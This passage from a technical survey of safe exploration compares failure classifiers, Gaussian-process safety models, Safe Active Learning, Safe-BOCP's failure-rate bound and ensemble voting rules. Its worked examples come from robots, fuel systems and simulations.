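Violation Avoidance (Kaji, Ikeda and Kita, 2009) uses the simplest rule, which gives an untried input the label of the nearest tried one. It replaces the usual way an evolutionary algorithm generates new candidates, so as to avoid risky ones. The distance is weighted so that a small change in a sensitive input can count as a large one. If the highest safe trial is at 3 and the lowest failure is at 10, the rule predicts that every setting below 6.5 is safe. If the real limit is 4, settings between 4 and 6.5 will fail despite that prediction. The rule also doesn't estimate the probability that a prediction is wrong.

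Sacher and colleagues use a least-squares support vector machine. It records each successful trial as +1 and each failed trial as −1, then fits a score

s(x) = α₁r(x₁, x) + α₂r(x₂, x) + … + b,

where r is a bell-shaped bump centred on a tried input and b is a constant. A positive score means "safe". The program chooses the width of the bumps, and how heavily to penalise errors, by repeatedly leaving out one trial and predicting its label from the others. It then converts the score to a probability with an S-shaped curve.

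Bachoc, Helbert and Picheny (2019), in *Gaussian process optimization with failures*, treat the label as the sign of a hidden Gaussian process Z, with x safe if Z(x) is positive. Their program generates many sets of values for Z at the tried inputs, with signs that match the labels. It computes the probability that Z(x) is positive given each set, and averages these probabilities to estimate how likely x is to be safe.

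The model is meant for deterministic failures, where repeating a trial always gives the same label. The probability of safety at a tried input is therefore exactly 0 or 1. Standard Gaussian-process classifiers still give tried inputs a probability between 0 and 1, and they make the transition from safe to unsafe more gradual.

A short calculation shows how much less a label contains than a reading. If Z has mean zero and there has been one safe trial, the probability that x is safe is

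1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

where ρ is the correlation between Z at x and Z at the tried input. With the squared exponential kernel, this is 84 per cent at half a length scale and 71 per cent at one. In the earlier example, a single reading of 1.1 gave a probability of about 98 per cent at half a length scale. With only the label "safe", the probability falls to 98 per cent at a distance of just 0.07 length scales.

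*Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* therefore keeps the readings from successful trials. It models a measured quantity, such as electric current, and an unknown limit above which the robot crashes. A successful trial provides the reading and shows that it was below the limit, while a crash shows only that the quantity was above the limit. The method estimates the limit together with the kernel's settings.

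The researchers tested the algorithm on a small four-legged robot whose motors shut down in mid-jump if they draw too much current. Over 50 jumps, the algorithm adjusted four controller settings. The best jump raised the robot's body to 0.78 metres, compared with 0.65 metres after manual tuning. In that jump, the eight motors' peak currents added up to about 104 amperes. The algorithm estimated the limit, which was unknown beforehand, at 112.34 amperes.

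The researchers suggest using this estimated limit in later safety mechanisms, but staying below it does not guarantee safety. The model always places it above the highest current recorded in a successful jump. In the paper's simulations, the average estimate was slightly above the true limit, so it would allow some unsafe currents.

All four methods need failures in their data to find a boundary. If every trial was safe, the nearest-neighbour rule predicts that the whole space is safe. The support vector machine does the same, because its equations give b = 1 and set every α to zero. In the model of Bachoc and colleagues, raising the mean of Z always makes an all-safe record more likely, so the fitted probability of safety approaches 1 everywhere. In the robot's model, a higher limit always fits a record of only successes better, and only the prior distribution keeps the estimate down.

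Sacher et al. and Bachoc et al. avoid this problem by starting with trials spread over the whole space. In one application, Bachoc et al. ran 75 simulations of this kind before the search began, and 18 failed.

### Why the usual selection rule takes risks

These models predict which trials are likely to fail, but the search also needs a rule for choosing among them. A common choice is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best value found so far, counting a worse result as zero. If M is the best value, and the model predicts the performance at x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

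EI(x) = (μ − M)·Φ(u) + σ·φ(u), with u = (μ − M)/σ.

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and φ is its density. Bachoc and colleagues multiply EI(x) by the probability of no failure and try the input with the highest product. In this example, the best value so far is 1.

| Candidate | Predicted performance | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Probability of safety | Product |
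|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.99 | 0.039 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.315 | 0.30 | 0.095 |

The rule picks B, even though B has a 70 per cent chance of failing. It would switch to A only if B's chance of being safe fell below about 13 per cent.

This happens because the formula treats a failure as no worse than a success that brings no improvement. That is reasonable when a failure wastes an hour of computing, but not when it destroys a drone.

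An obvious remedy is to require a minimum probability of safety. Sacher and colleagues do this in two of the four selection rules they use in turn, but they set the minimum at only 0.5. Another of their rules multiplies expected improvement by P(1 − P), where P is the probability of safety. This factor is largest at P = 0.5, so the rule favours trials whose safety is hardest to predict, which helps locate the boundary.

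In a test with two inputs, the classifier-based method found the optimum after 142 attempts, of which 51 failed. An evolutionary algorithm needed 599 attempts to reach a slightly better value, and 198 of them failed. The classifier prevented many failures, but more than a third of the method's attempts still failed.

A stricter minimum would reduce the risk of each trial, but small risks still add up over a run.

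Bachoc and colleagues also prove that, with suitable kernels, their algorithm eventually finds the best safe input. They do this by showing that its trials come arbitrarily close to every point in the space. Some of those points lie inside the unsafe region, so under these conditions some trials will keep failing for as long as the algorithm runs.

They applied the method to the design of a car's cooling fan, with 15 inputs and a simulation that sometimes crashed. After 75 initial simulations, the search ran 100 more, and 23 of them crashed. When they used a standard Gaussian-process classifier instead of their own, 34 crashed. In both cases the fan's efficiency rose from 0.70 to 0.75. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference in crashes could be partly luck.

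The robot paper has more data on failure rates. It compared several methods on three test functions, with 100 runs of 100 trials each. Exactly half of each input space was unsafe, so choosing inputs at random would fail about 50 per cent of the time.

| Method | Failed trials, 10 inputs | Failed trials, 6 inputs | Failed trials, 2 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed high penalty for each crash | 47% | 35% | 30% |
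| Crash labels plus readings from successes, limit unknown | 22% | 31% | 21% |
| Gaussian-process classifier, local search | 14% | 19% | 4% |
| Readings from all trials, limit known | 7% | 52% | 25% |
| SafeOpt | – | – | 0% |

Methods given more information did not always fail less often. The method in the fourth row was given the true limit and a reading even after a crash, yet with six inputs it failed slightly more often than random choice would. The classifier was given only labels, but it failed less often on two of the three functions.

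This is probably because the classifier's search expanded gradually from its starting point, while the methods in the first, second and fourth rows could jump anywhere. The classifier's search missed better safe regions elsewhere. SafeOpt had no failures, but it never left the region where it started. A method can therefore have a low failure rate more because of where it searches than because it predicts safety well.

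### What the probabilities assume

A rule that requires a 99 per cent probability of safety works only if that probability is accurate. A classifier is *calibrated* if, for example, 99 per cent of the inputs to which it gives a 99 per cent probability of safety are safe. Calibration is an average over the whole input space, so a calibrated classifier can still give badly wrong probabilities in one region.

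The boundary also has to be simple enough for the model. If a narrow unsafe strip runs between two safe trials, a model with wide bumps may give the strip a high probability of being safe. Narrower bumps make this less likely, but then each trial provides information about a smaller area.

Sacher and colleagues saw this trade-off in their test with two inputs. After 50 attempts, the line where P = 0.5 was close to the true boundary. After 100, it followed the boundary only near the optimum, where most recent trials were. The program had adjusted the model to the sharp transition there, and the probability quickly returned to about 0.5 away from the trials. They consider this desirable because it lets the search return to areas that the model had ruled out too early. A search that must avoid failures would have to stay out of all those areas.

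The assumption most likely to fail is that the next trial will resemble past ones. Suppose a classifier labels 99 per cent of randomly chosen settings correctly. An optimiser chooses settings for high performance rather than at random, so if the best-performing settings lie close to failure, it may soon try one of the 1 per cent that the classifier gets wrong.

Conformal prediction, a standard way to attach a guarantee to a classifier's scores, has the same limitation. Suppose an engineer sets aside 99 randomly drawn unsafe inputs and permits only inputs that score higher than all of them. Another unsafe input drawn the same way is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at most a 1 per cent chance of being permitted.

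This guarantee applies to a random unsafe input, not to one that an optimiser picks. If 5,000 of 10,000 settings are unsafe, as many as 50 can be expected to pass, and those may be the ones the optimiser picks. Collecting the 99 examples also requires 99 failures, unless the examples come from existing records.

Statisticians can correct for a known change in how inputs are chosen by giving some past trials more weight. Exploration leads to regions with no past trials, where this correction doesn't help. The online conformal method of Zhang and colleagues doesn't need randomly chosen inputs, but it has to learn from failures.

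A Bayesian model can handle actively chosen trials if its prior is right. Bachoc and colleagues prove that, given the labels, their hidden process has the same distribution as if all the inputs had been fixed in advance. This result assumes a known mean and kernel, but the program has to estimate both from the same trials.

In simulations by Bachoc and colleagues, the true mean of the hidden process was 0, so half of the space was unsafe on average. Across four sets of simulations, the average estimate of this mean got worse with more data, rising from between 0.26 and 0.41 after 10 chosen trials to between 0.41 and 0.64 after 41. They explain that the search had tried too few inputs in the crash areas, because those inputs provide no information about performance. With an estimated mean of 0.64, the model gives an input far from all trials a 74 per cent probability of being safe, when the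 correct figure is 50 per cent.

Neural networks can replace these models when the inputs are camera images or the states of a robot. In reinforcement learning, a *safety critic* is a network that estimates how likely an agent is to fail after taking a given action in a given state. The critic learns from states that earlier versions of the agent visited. As the agent changes, it reaches other states, where the critic's estimates may be far too optimistic. Training several critics and comparing their estimates can reveal some of these errors, but not those that all the critics share.

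### When a classifier is the better choice

Classifiers have advantages when failures do little harm. According to the survey by Kim and colleagues, Violation Avoidance and the methods of Sacher and Bachoc do not need a safe seed. The robot's algorithm doesn't need one either. Until its first success, it ignores performance and tries the input most likely to be safe. SafeOpt cannot start without a seed, so an engineer who does not yet know any setting at which a simulation runs cannot use it.

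Classifiers can also handle safety functions that jump, such as the contact force when a robot arm touches a wall, because a classifier needs only the position of the jump, not its height. Sacher and colleagues add that one classifier can cover many constraints, since a trial counts as unsafe if it violates any of them. The usual approach fits a separate Gaussian process to each constraint.

A separate classifier adds another model with its own settings. Stenger and colleagues describe a simpler way to handle crashes. At each failed input, the program adds an artificial, pessimistic reading based on the Gaussian process's prediction there. This steers the search away from the crash without a hand-picked penalty, and the rule for selecting trials can stay the same. The method is a heuristic with no safety guarantee, and like the classifiers, it learns where a crash region is only after a crash.

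## What does a limit on expected failures guarantee?

Classifiers and Gaussian processes estimate how likely the next trial is to be safe. An engineer planning a hundred trials also wants to know how many failures to expect, how likely the run is to have none, and how many an unlucky run could have. A guarantee about one of these quantities may barely constrain the others.

### Four guarantees and the links between them

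Let T be the number of trials in a run and N the number that fail. Researchers state safety guarantees in four main ways:

- *Per-trial:* each trial is safe with probability at least 1 − p.
- *Whole-run:* the probability that N = 0 is at least 1 − δ.
- *Expected-count:* the expected number of failures, E[N], is at most m.
- *Rate:* the fraction of failed trials, N/T, is at most α.

If each of T trials fails with probability at most p, the expected number of failures E[N] is at most T·p. This holds whether or not the trials are independent, because E[N] is the sum of their failure probabilities.

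Markov's inequality connects the expected count to the whole run. Runs with k or more failures add at least k·P(N ≥ k) to the average, so

P(N ≥ k) ≤ E[N]/k.

With k = 1, the chance of any failure is at most m. An expected count of 0.01 therefore guarantees at least a 99 per cent chance of a run without failures. An expected count of 1 gives no such guarantee, because the upper bound on the chance of a failure is then 100 per cent.

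Suppose a run has 100 trials, each safe with probability 0.99. The expected number of failures is 1, but the chance of having none depends on how the failures are related.

| How failures occur | Chance of no failures | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 37% | 0.3% |
| One random trial fails in every run | 0% | 0% |
| Five random trials fail in one run out of five | 80% | 20% |
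| All 100 trials fail in one run out of 100 | 99% | 1% |

Failures in safe exploration are rarely independent, because one wrong length scale or norm bound can affect many trials. But if each trial has at least a 99 per cent chance of avoiding failure, whatever happened in earlier trials, the chance of no failures in 100 trials is still at least 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

An engineer can turn a per-trial guarantee into one for the whole run by dividing δ by the number of trials. For a 99 per cent chance of no failures in 100 trials, each trial may fail with probability at most 0.0001. If failures in different trials were independent, this limit could rise only to 0.0001005, so dividing δ makes it only slightly stricter than necessary in that case.

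A rate guarantee limits every run of T trials to αT failures, so the expected count is also at most αT. A limit on the expected count is weaker, because individual runs can exceed it. If one failure is expected in 100 trials, Markov's inequality shows only that at most one run in five has a failure rate of 5 per cent or more. A guarantee about only the long-run rate, as T goes to infinity, allows any finite number of failures at the start, so a useful rate guarantee has to specify the length of the run.

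### Safe Active Learning

*Active learning* means choosing each trial for the information it will add to a model. The aim is an accurate model of the whole safe region, whereas SafeOpt searches for the best input. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, 2015) added a safety condition for each trial, for use on machines such as combustion engines and gas turbines.

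Their method, Safe Active Learning, uses numerical warnings as well as safe and unsafe labels. It assumes that the machine gives such a warning near the boundary of the safe region, while trials farther away may return only a label. Schillinger (2019), in *Safe and Dynamic Design of Experiments*, gives an example from engines that burn extra fuel to protect their parts from heat. A sensor measures the air-fuel ratio on a scale where 1 means no extra fuel. Readings between about 0.7 and 1 show how close the engine is to its limit. A reading of 1 shows only that the engine is safe, and below 0.68 the engine could stall.

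The user converts such measurements into a signal g that is positive when the machine is safe and negative when it is not. If a temperature must stay below 80 °C and normally starts at 20 °C, the signal could be (80 − temperature)/60. A reading of 65 °C then gives 0.25, a warning that the limit is fairly close.

The program fits two Gaussian processes. One models the output f that the engineer wants to learn. The other is a safety classifier, which learns from values of g where the machine provides them and from labels elsewhere. Because of the labels, the second model has no exact formula, so the program uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the true distribution with a normal one centred on the true distribution's peak.

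Each new trial is the input with the largest standard deviation σ_f(x) among those that satisfy

μ_g(x) − ν·σ_g(x) ≥ 0.

Here μ_g and σ_g are the mean and standard deviation of the safety signal. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ has entropy ½·ln(2πeσ²), so the input with the largest σ_f also has the output with the highest entropy.

Setting ν to 2.33 requires a 99 per cent probability of safety, and setting it to 0 requires 50 per cent. With ν = 2.33, the program permits an input with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, since 0.5 − 2.33 × 0.2 is positive. It rejects an input with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.4, despite its higher predicted safety, since 0.7 − 2.33 × 0.4 is negative.

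Schreiter and colleagues proved an upper bound on the probability of failure and tested the method by exploring control policies that hold an inverted pendulum upright. *Data-efficient and safe learning with Gaussian processes* (Schreiter, 2020) also covers machines whose outputs change over time.

The condition with ν = 2.33 limits the risk of failure in each trial to 0.01, so it allows one expected failure over 100 trials. Raising ν to 3.72 lowers the risk per trial to 0.0001 and gives a 99 per cent chance of no failures in 100 trials. The same chance over 1,000 trials requires ν = 4.26. These higher values only give the stated guarantees if the model is right about events that happen once in 10,000 or 100,000 trials, and a run of ordinary length is too short to check that.

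### What went wrong on a real fuel system

The 2015 paper on Safe Active Learning assumes that the kernel's settings, including its length scale, are already known. Schillinger found this to be a problem when applying the method to the high-pressure fuel supply of a petrol engine. With few readings, the usual fitting method often chose too long a length scale, and the model then greatly overestimated the safe region.

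Schillinger set the length scale ℓ by a rule of thumb based on how often a random function crosses zero, instead of collecting more initial readings, which would all have to be safe. With a squared exponential kernel, such a function rises through zero 1/(2πℓ) times per unit of distance on average. If the safe region is a single interval, it may lie at the left end of the input range, in the middle or at the right end. From left to right, the signal rises through zero once in two of these cases and never in the other, so 2/3 times on average if all three are equally likely. For an input range of length 1, setting 1/(2πℓ) = 2/3 gives a length scale of about a quarter of the range.

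This gives the program a cautious starting length scale, and Schillinger lets the fitted value exceed it only gradually as data accumulate. But the rule describes a typical machine with one input, and a signal with a narrow dip would need a much shorter length scale.

The second problem was that failures could cluster. In an artificial example, the program chose five unsafe inputs in a row, all close together. A failed trial returned only the label "unsafe", which gave the output model no new data, so the same area remained the most informative one to try. The label also changed the safety model very little, because g might have been only just below zero. So the next input to pass the safety test was right beside the one that had failed.

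In one application, Schillinger replaced the classifier with ordinary Gaussian-process regression and recorded each failure as a fixed negative value, such as −0.1. A more negative value makes the program more cautious around failures. The user has to choose this additional number without a theorem to guide the choice.

If failures cluster, so that one makes another nearby likely, the per-trial condition no longer holds after the first failure. A run may then have many more failures than the 100 × 0.01 = 1 expected under that condition.

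### Safety along a whole trajectory

The pressure in a fuel system depends on recent inputs as well as current ones, so a setting that is safe when the engine reaches it slowly may be dangerous after a sudden change. The method in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong, 2024, a corrected version of their 2018 paper) therefore plans a short path of inputs, called a trajectory, instead of a single setting.

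In the experiments, each trajectory is a ramp with five points. The program requires the probability that the safety signal stays nonnegative at all five to exceed 1 − α, where α is now the permitted risk per ramp. Checking the points separately would not be enough, because if each has a 99 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all five are safe may be as low as 95 per cent.

Their theorem extends this to the whole run by adding up the failure probabilities of the individual trajectories. If the user sets α = δ/N, where N is the number of planned trajectories, the chance of any failure is at most δ. For 250 ramps and a δ of 5 per cent, each ramp must have at least a 99.98 per cent chance of being safe.

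The proof assumes that the Gaussian process has calibrated uncertainty after training on the initial safe trajectories. As stated, this means that the true signal lies within ν standard deviations of the mean as often as a normal distribution implies, for every ν. This condition covers one value at a time, but the safety of a ramp depends on five values together, so the process must also correctly model how its errors at those points are related. This must hold for the ramps that the program actually chooses, which tend to lie where the model has the least data.

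Zimmer and colleagues tested the method on a fuel-injection system in which pressure above 18 megapascals counts as a failure. The run began with 25 trajectories around a safe point chosen by an expert, followed by 250 ramps. The comparison with random safe ramps used an α of at least 0.5, so the theorem's bound on the chance of a failure is at least 250 × 0.5 = 125. Since a probability can't exceed 1, this bound provides no limit. The experiment tested learning speed rather than the whole-run guarantee.

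Crespi (2019), in *Dynamic Safe Active Learning with NARX Gaussian Processes*, notes that the experiment treated an analytical model as the true system, so it also put no real pump at risk. The model's normalised errors, compared with the real machine, were 22.2, 15.6 and 10.2 per cent on three data sets. An exploration that is safe in the model could therefore still exceed the pressure limit on the machine.

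It is also hard to check that a ramp meets a strict α. The probability that a whole ramp is safe has no simple formula, so the program draws many random signals from the Gaussian process and counts how many stay safe. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below 0.0002, it needs about 15,000 draws with none unsafe, and it has to check many candidate ramps before choosing the next one.

Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024) reduced this work by estimating a median instead of the probability of a very rare event. They first convert the safety question into one about a Gaussian process with mean zero. The highest value of such a process along a path is unlikely to be far above its median, and a known inequality bounds the probability that it is. A moderate number of draws is enough to estimate the median, and they adapt that number to the case. Faster checks let the program explore more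 in the same time, but the result is still a probability under the fitted Gaussian process.

*Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Decision-Making* (Li, Toussaint and colleagues, 2025) goes further and removes the check on the probability of safety before each trial. The method trains a neural network on simulated safety problems, with functions drawn from Gaussian processes, and the network then proposes each real trial directly. This is fast enough for machines that need immediate decisions, but safety depends on how well the network learned to avoid unsafe trials in simulation and on how closely the real machine's safety function resembles the simulated ones.

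### A failure rate that does not depend on the model

Zhang and colleagues keep the Gaussian process but do not rely on it for safety. Their algorithm, Safe-BOCP, counts failures and adjusts the confidence multiplier β to keep the count below a limit. It needs a safe seed to return to.

After each trial, the algorithm updates a number Δ, which measures how far the failures so far exceed an internal target a:

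Δₜ₊₁ = Δₜ + η·(eₜ − a).

Here eₜ is 1 if trial t failed and 0 if it was safe, and η is a step size. A failure therefore raises Δ and a safe trial lowers it. The algorithm then sets

β = Φ⁻¹((1 + Δ)/2)

when Δ is between 0 and 1, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If Δ is negative, β is 0, and the algorithm permits every input whose predicted mean reaches the safety threshold. If Δ is 1 or more, β is infinite and only the seed remains.

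Suppose the run has 50 trials, the permitted rate is 0.3, η is 2 and Δ starts at 0. The formula below then gives an internal target, a, of about 0.276. If the first trial fails and the next three are safe, the multiplier changes as follows.

| Latest trial | Δ | Next β |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1.45 | infinite (seed only) |
| Safe | 0.90 | 1.6 |
| Safe | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Safe | −0.20 | 0 |

The proof rests on the return to the seed. A failure can happen only while Δ is below 1, and one failure raises Δ by η(1 − a), so Δ always stays below 1 + η(1 − a). After T trials with N failures, Δ has changed by exactly η(N − aT). Combining these two facts gives

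N ≤ a(T − 1) + 1 + (1 − Δ₁)/η,

where Δ₁ is the starting value. Zhang and colleagues choose a so that the right-hand side equals αT, which means

a = (αT − 1 − (1 − Δ₁)/η)/(T − 1).

In the example, the bound is 0.276 × 49 + 1.5, or 15 failures, which is 30 per cent of 50.

This argument does not depend on the kernel, the norm or the smoothness of the safety function. A bad Gaussian process causes failures sooner, so the algorithm spends more of the run at the seed. The error reduces performance but cannot push the failure rate above its limit.

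The guarantee holds only if the seed remains safe every time the algorithm returns to it, which may not be true of a machine that wears out. The argument also requires a ≥ 0, so the run must be long enough for the permitted rate to allow at least 1 + (1 − Δ₁)/η failures. The theorem covers any positive rate α, but a rate of 0.5 per cent over 100 trials would allow only half a failure, which means none.

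The limit applies to the whole run, so parts of the run can have a higher failure rate. In the example, two of the first five trials may fail, a rate of 40 per cent. A long safe period also allows more failures later. After 20 safe trials, Δ is about −11, and it would take eight failures in a row to bring β above 0. The Gaussian process also learns from those failures and may steer the search away from them, but the rate guarantee holds even if it does not.

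A much simpler failure budget gives the same guarantee when there is no noise. The engineer could use any search method, count the failures, and test only the safe seed after the fifteenth. Safe-BOCP also spreads its caution over the run, becoming more cautious after each failure and less cautious after safe trials.

### Noise and the reported results

With noisy readings, an unsafe trial can look safe and go uncounted. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a trial as a failure unless its reading exceeds the threshold by a set margin. They choose the margin so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, they count every unsafe trial in the run. For 25 trials, normally distributed noise and a δ of 10 per cent, the margin is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise.

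This requires an upper bound on how often the noise is large, which the engineer can know in advance or estimate from samples. If the seed is only slightly above the threshold, many of its readings fall within the margin. The algorithm then counts those readings as failures and may stay at the seed for the rest of the run, which wastes trials but causes no harm.

In a test with one input and no noise, Zhang and colleagues gave the Gaussian process a length scale three times too long. After 25 trials, SafeOpt had reached 94.5 per cent of the best possible value, but its failure rate was above 30 per cent. Safe-BOCP, which was allowed a failure rate of 30 per cent, stayed within that limit and reached 97.5 per cent of the best value by trial 20. These figures are averages over 1,000 runs.

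With the correct kernel and a valid norm bound, however, SafeOpt had no failures in 20 trials and reached about 83 per cent of the best value. Safe-BOCP, which was allowed to fail in 10 per cent of trials, reached 84.5 per cent. An engineer who could trust the kernel would gain very little by accepting those failures.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the film-recommendation test, this time counting any rating below 4 as a failure. SafeOpt did not avoid failures, while Safe-BOCP kept the fraction of disliked films below each chosen limit. In a simulated chemical reactor, with temperature and acidity as inputs, Safe-BOCP met its target at every noise level, but SafeOpt met it only when the noise was large. More noise widens SafeOpt's error margin, which here partly made up for the wrong model. Avery and colleagues use the same rule for updating β in their 2026 work on safe optimisation.

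### Limits on expected cost in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually expresses safety as a limit on an average. Its standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Li and colleagues describe as a common basis for safe reinforcement learning. In each state, the agent chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. Each step brings a reward rₜ and a cost cₜ, and the problem is to

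maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d.

The discount factor γ is at most 1 and reduces the weight of later steps, and d is the cost limit. If each failure costs 1 and γ = 1, the constraint is an expected-count guarantee with m = d. By Markov's inequality, setting d to 0.01 would then ensure that at least 99 per cent of runs have no failures.

When the discount factor γ is below 1, the constraint no longer limits the number of failures. If γ is 0.99, an agent that is safe for the first 500 steps and fails at every step after that has an expected discounted cost of about 0.66, which satisfies a limit of 1.

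The constraint usually applies to the finished policy, not to the trials that produced it. A common training method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and raises λ while the measured cost is above the limit d. The agent has to exceed the limit for a while before λ is high enough to bring the cost down. Safe-BOCP also reacts to past failures, but it limits how many can happen during learning by returning to the seed. Without a comparable fallback, an agent can fail thousands of times during training and still satisfy the constraint at the end.

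### Rare disasters and unequal harms

A limit on the average number of failures permits rare, very bad runs, and maximising reward can produce them. Suppose a delivery robot can take a careful route with a reward of 1 and no failures, or a fast route with a reward of 3 and ten failures. Without a limit, the best policy always takes the fast route. With a limit of one expected failure per run, the best policy takes the fast route at random in one run out of ten, and each of those runs still has ten failures. The average reward is then 1.2, and the average number of failures is 1.

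One remedy is to limit the *conditional value at risk*, which here is the average number of failures over only the worst runs. Over the worst tenth of runs, the random policy averages ten failures, so a limit of 1 would exclude it. But estimating an average over rare runs takes more data, and in safe exploration the most informative data come from the runs that the limit is meant to prevent.

A limit on expected failures also counts a scratched part and a destroyed engine equally. The engineer can weight them by severity, say 1 and 1,000. Limiting the expected total weight to 1 per run then allows an average of either one scratch per run or one destroyed engine per thousand runs. The engineer must still judge whether these harms are equally acceptable, since no theorem determines this. If they are not, separate constraints are better, such as a rate limit for scratches and a whole-run guarantee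 for the engine.

When a failure ends the run, an average guarantee and a whole-run guarantee are the same. A drone that breaks in its first crash can fail only once, so the number of failures N is 0 or 1, and its expected value equals the probability of a failure. A rate guarantee doesn't help in this case, because Safe-BOCP can bring the failure rate back down only if the drone still works after each failure.

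### Is a modest guarantee better than a broken one?

When some failures are tolerable, a guaranteed limit on the failure rate lets the engineer plan for them. With a limit of 10 per cent over 50 trials, the engineer can have five spare parts ready. A method that aims for no failures gives the engineer no reason to keep spares, but SafeOpt would have needed several in the test with the wrong length scale.

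However, a method that keeps its guarantee does not always have fewer failures. In the experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, SafeOpt with a multiplier of 2 failed at least once in only about 4 per cent of its runs, whereas a rate limit of 10 per cent allows two failures in every run of twenty trials. An engineer who cares about the typical number of failures might reasonably prefer SafeOpt, but one who needs a firm maximum would not, because SafeOpt failed far more often on some functions.

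The two approaches can also be combined. The proof for Safe-BOCP requires a return to the seed when Δ reaches 1, but it does not restrict the multiplier β before then. An algorithm could therefore use the larger of two multipliers, one calculated from a norm bound and the other from the failure count. If the norm bound is correct, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. If it is wrong and the readings have no noise, the failure rate still stays at or below α. Exploration is slower, because the algorithm is at least as cautious as the norm bound requires.

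## Does an ensemble of safety models make exploration safer?

An ensemble is a group of models of the same unknown function that a method uses together to judge safety. An algorithm that uses the larger of two confidence multipliers relies on a small ensemble, since it permits a trial only if the trial passes the safety test with both multipliers. Adding models can prevent failures, but this depends on how the method combines their predictions and how often the models are wrong about the same inputs.

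### How the models' errors combine

Suppose three models, A, B and C, each produce a certified set. A model errs if its set contains an unsafe input at any time during the run. The probability of an error is at most 0.05 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.20 for C.

Under *unanimity*, the ensemble permits an input only if all three models certify it. If at least one model makes no error, every permitted input is safe and no trial fails, and the engineer doesn't need to know which model is correct. A failure requires all three models to err, which can't happen more often than A errs, so its probability is at most 0.05. If the errors are independent, the limit falls to 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001.

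Under *any-approval*, one model's certificate is enough. A single wrong set can then cause a failure, so all three must be correct.

Majority voting permits an input that at least two models certify, so a failure requires at least two models to err. Any two of the three include A or B, so the probability of failure is at most 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15.

| Rule | Models that must be correct | Highest chance of failure | If errors are independent |
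|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | at least one | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Majority | at least two | 0.15 | 0.033 |
| Any-approval | all three | 0.35 | 0.316 |

Majority voting can therefore be three times as risky as using A alone. Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, show that if each of any number of models errs with probability at most α, the majority errs with probability at most 2α, however the errors are related. This follows from Markov's inequality, because the expected fraction of wrong models is at most α and the majority is wrong only if that fraction is at least one half.

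For three models with α = 0.05, a slightly sharper version of the bound gives 0.075, and the majority vote can reach this error rate. Suppose that whenever any model errs, exactly two do, and that each of the three possible pairs errs in 2.5 per cent of runs. Each model then errs in 5 per cent of runs, but the majority errs in 7.5 per cent.

These rules are easy to compute when each of the three models gives a lower bound on the safety function. Unanimity uses the lowest bound, majority voting uses the middle one, and any-approval uses the highest.

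The calculation assumes that each model's error probability holds for the trials the ensemble chooses. A valid Lipschitz bound and a Gaussian-process bound that covers every input throughout the run both meet this condition, but a classifier tested only on random inputs does not.

If an ensemble tries only points that all its models classify as safe, adding a model can never make it less safe, but can stop it from exploring. In the experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, SafeOpt with a norm bound twice the correct value never started exploring in 68 per cent of runs. An ensemble that included this model would also have failed to start in those runs, however good its other models were.

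### When the certified sets are nested

If one model in an ensemble is always the most cautious, requiring all the models to agree that an input is safe gives the same result as using that model alone. Suppose three Lipschitz models use the constants 1, 2 and 4, and a trial shows that the safety function is at least 1 above the threshold. The models certify inputs within distances of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 of the tested input, respectively. The inputs certified by all three are those within 0.25, the same set that the model with constant 4 certifies alone. After several trials, each model's certified set is a union of balls around tested inputs, and the set for constant 4 still lies inside the other two.

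Majority voting among these models is equivalent to using the constant 2. If the true constant is 3, the model with constant 4 is valid, but the other two outvote it. They permit inputs at a distance of 0.5, where the function can be 0.5 below the threshold. Permitting an input when any one model approves it is worse, because that is equivalent to using the constant 1.

The same is true of Gaussian processes that share a kernel and data but use different norm bounds, since the highest bound gives the widest margin everywhere. Processes with different length scales also predict different means, so each may reject inputs that another certifies. Requiring all members to agree can then be safer than relying on any one of them, but if every length scale is too long, they may still all certify the same unsafe input.

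### Pairing a Lipschitz model with a classifier

A Lipschitz certificate and a classifier rely on very different assumptions, so one might catch errors that the other misses. If both must approve each trial and the Lipschitz constant L is valid, the run has no failures even if the classifier is useless. If L is too low, safety depends on whether the classifier rejects the unsafe inputs that the Lipschitz model permits.

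Suppose a safe trial at 0 has a margin of 1 and the engineer sets the Lipschitz bound L to 2, which certifies inputs out to 0.5. The safety function actually falls at a rate of 4, so inputs beyond 0.25 are unsafe. If an old record shows a failure at 0.4, a nearest-neighbour classifier predicts that only inputs below 0.2 are safe. An ensemble that requires both models to approve an input therefore excludes the unsafe inputs between 0.25 and 0.5 that the Lipschitz bound alone would have allowed.

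Without that record, the classifier is trained only on safe labels and classifies every input as safe. The pair then permits inputs out to 0.5, the same as the Lipschitz model alone. A hard-safety search produces no failures, so the classifier's failure data must come from elsewhere, such as a simulator or an older machine that fails at the same inputs. This data is especially useful where the safety function jumps, because no Lipschitz constant is valid there.

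Permitting an input when any one model approves it would speed up the search but lose the guarantee. If the recorded failure were at 3, the classifier alone would permit inputs out to 1.5, three times the Lipschitz radius, and failures could occur even with a correct L. It is safer to let the classifier choose only among inputs that the Lipschitz model has already certified, as LoSBO does with its Gaussian process.

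No published method appears to require both a Lipschitz model and a separate classifier to label a state as safe. The survey by Kim and colleagues puts Lipschitz methods and classifiers in separate groups. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018) comes close. It trains a network to satisfy a Lipschitz condition and classifies a state as safe if the network's output is below a certain level. But it uses a single model, so there is no second check on states that are wrongly classified as safe.

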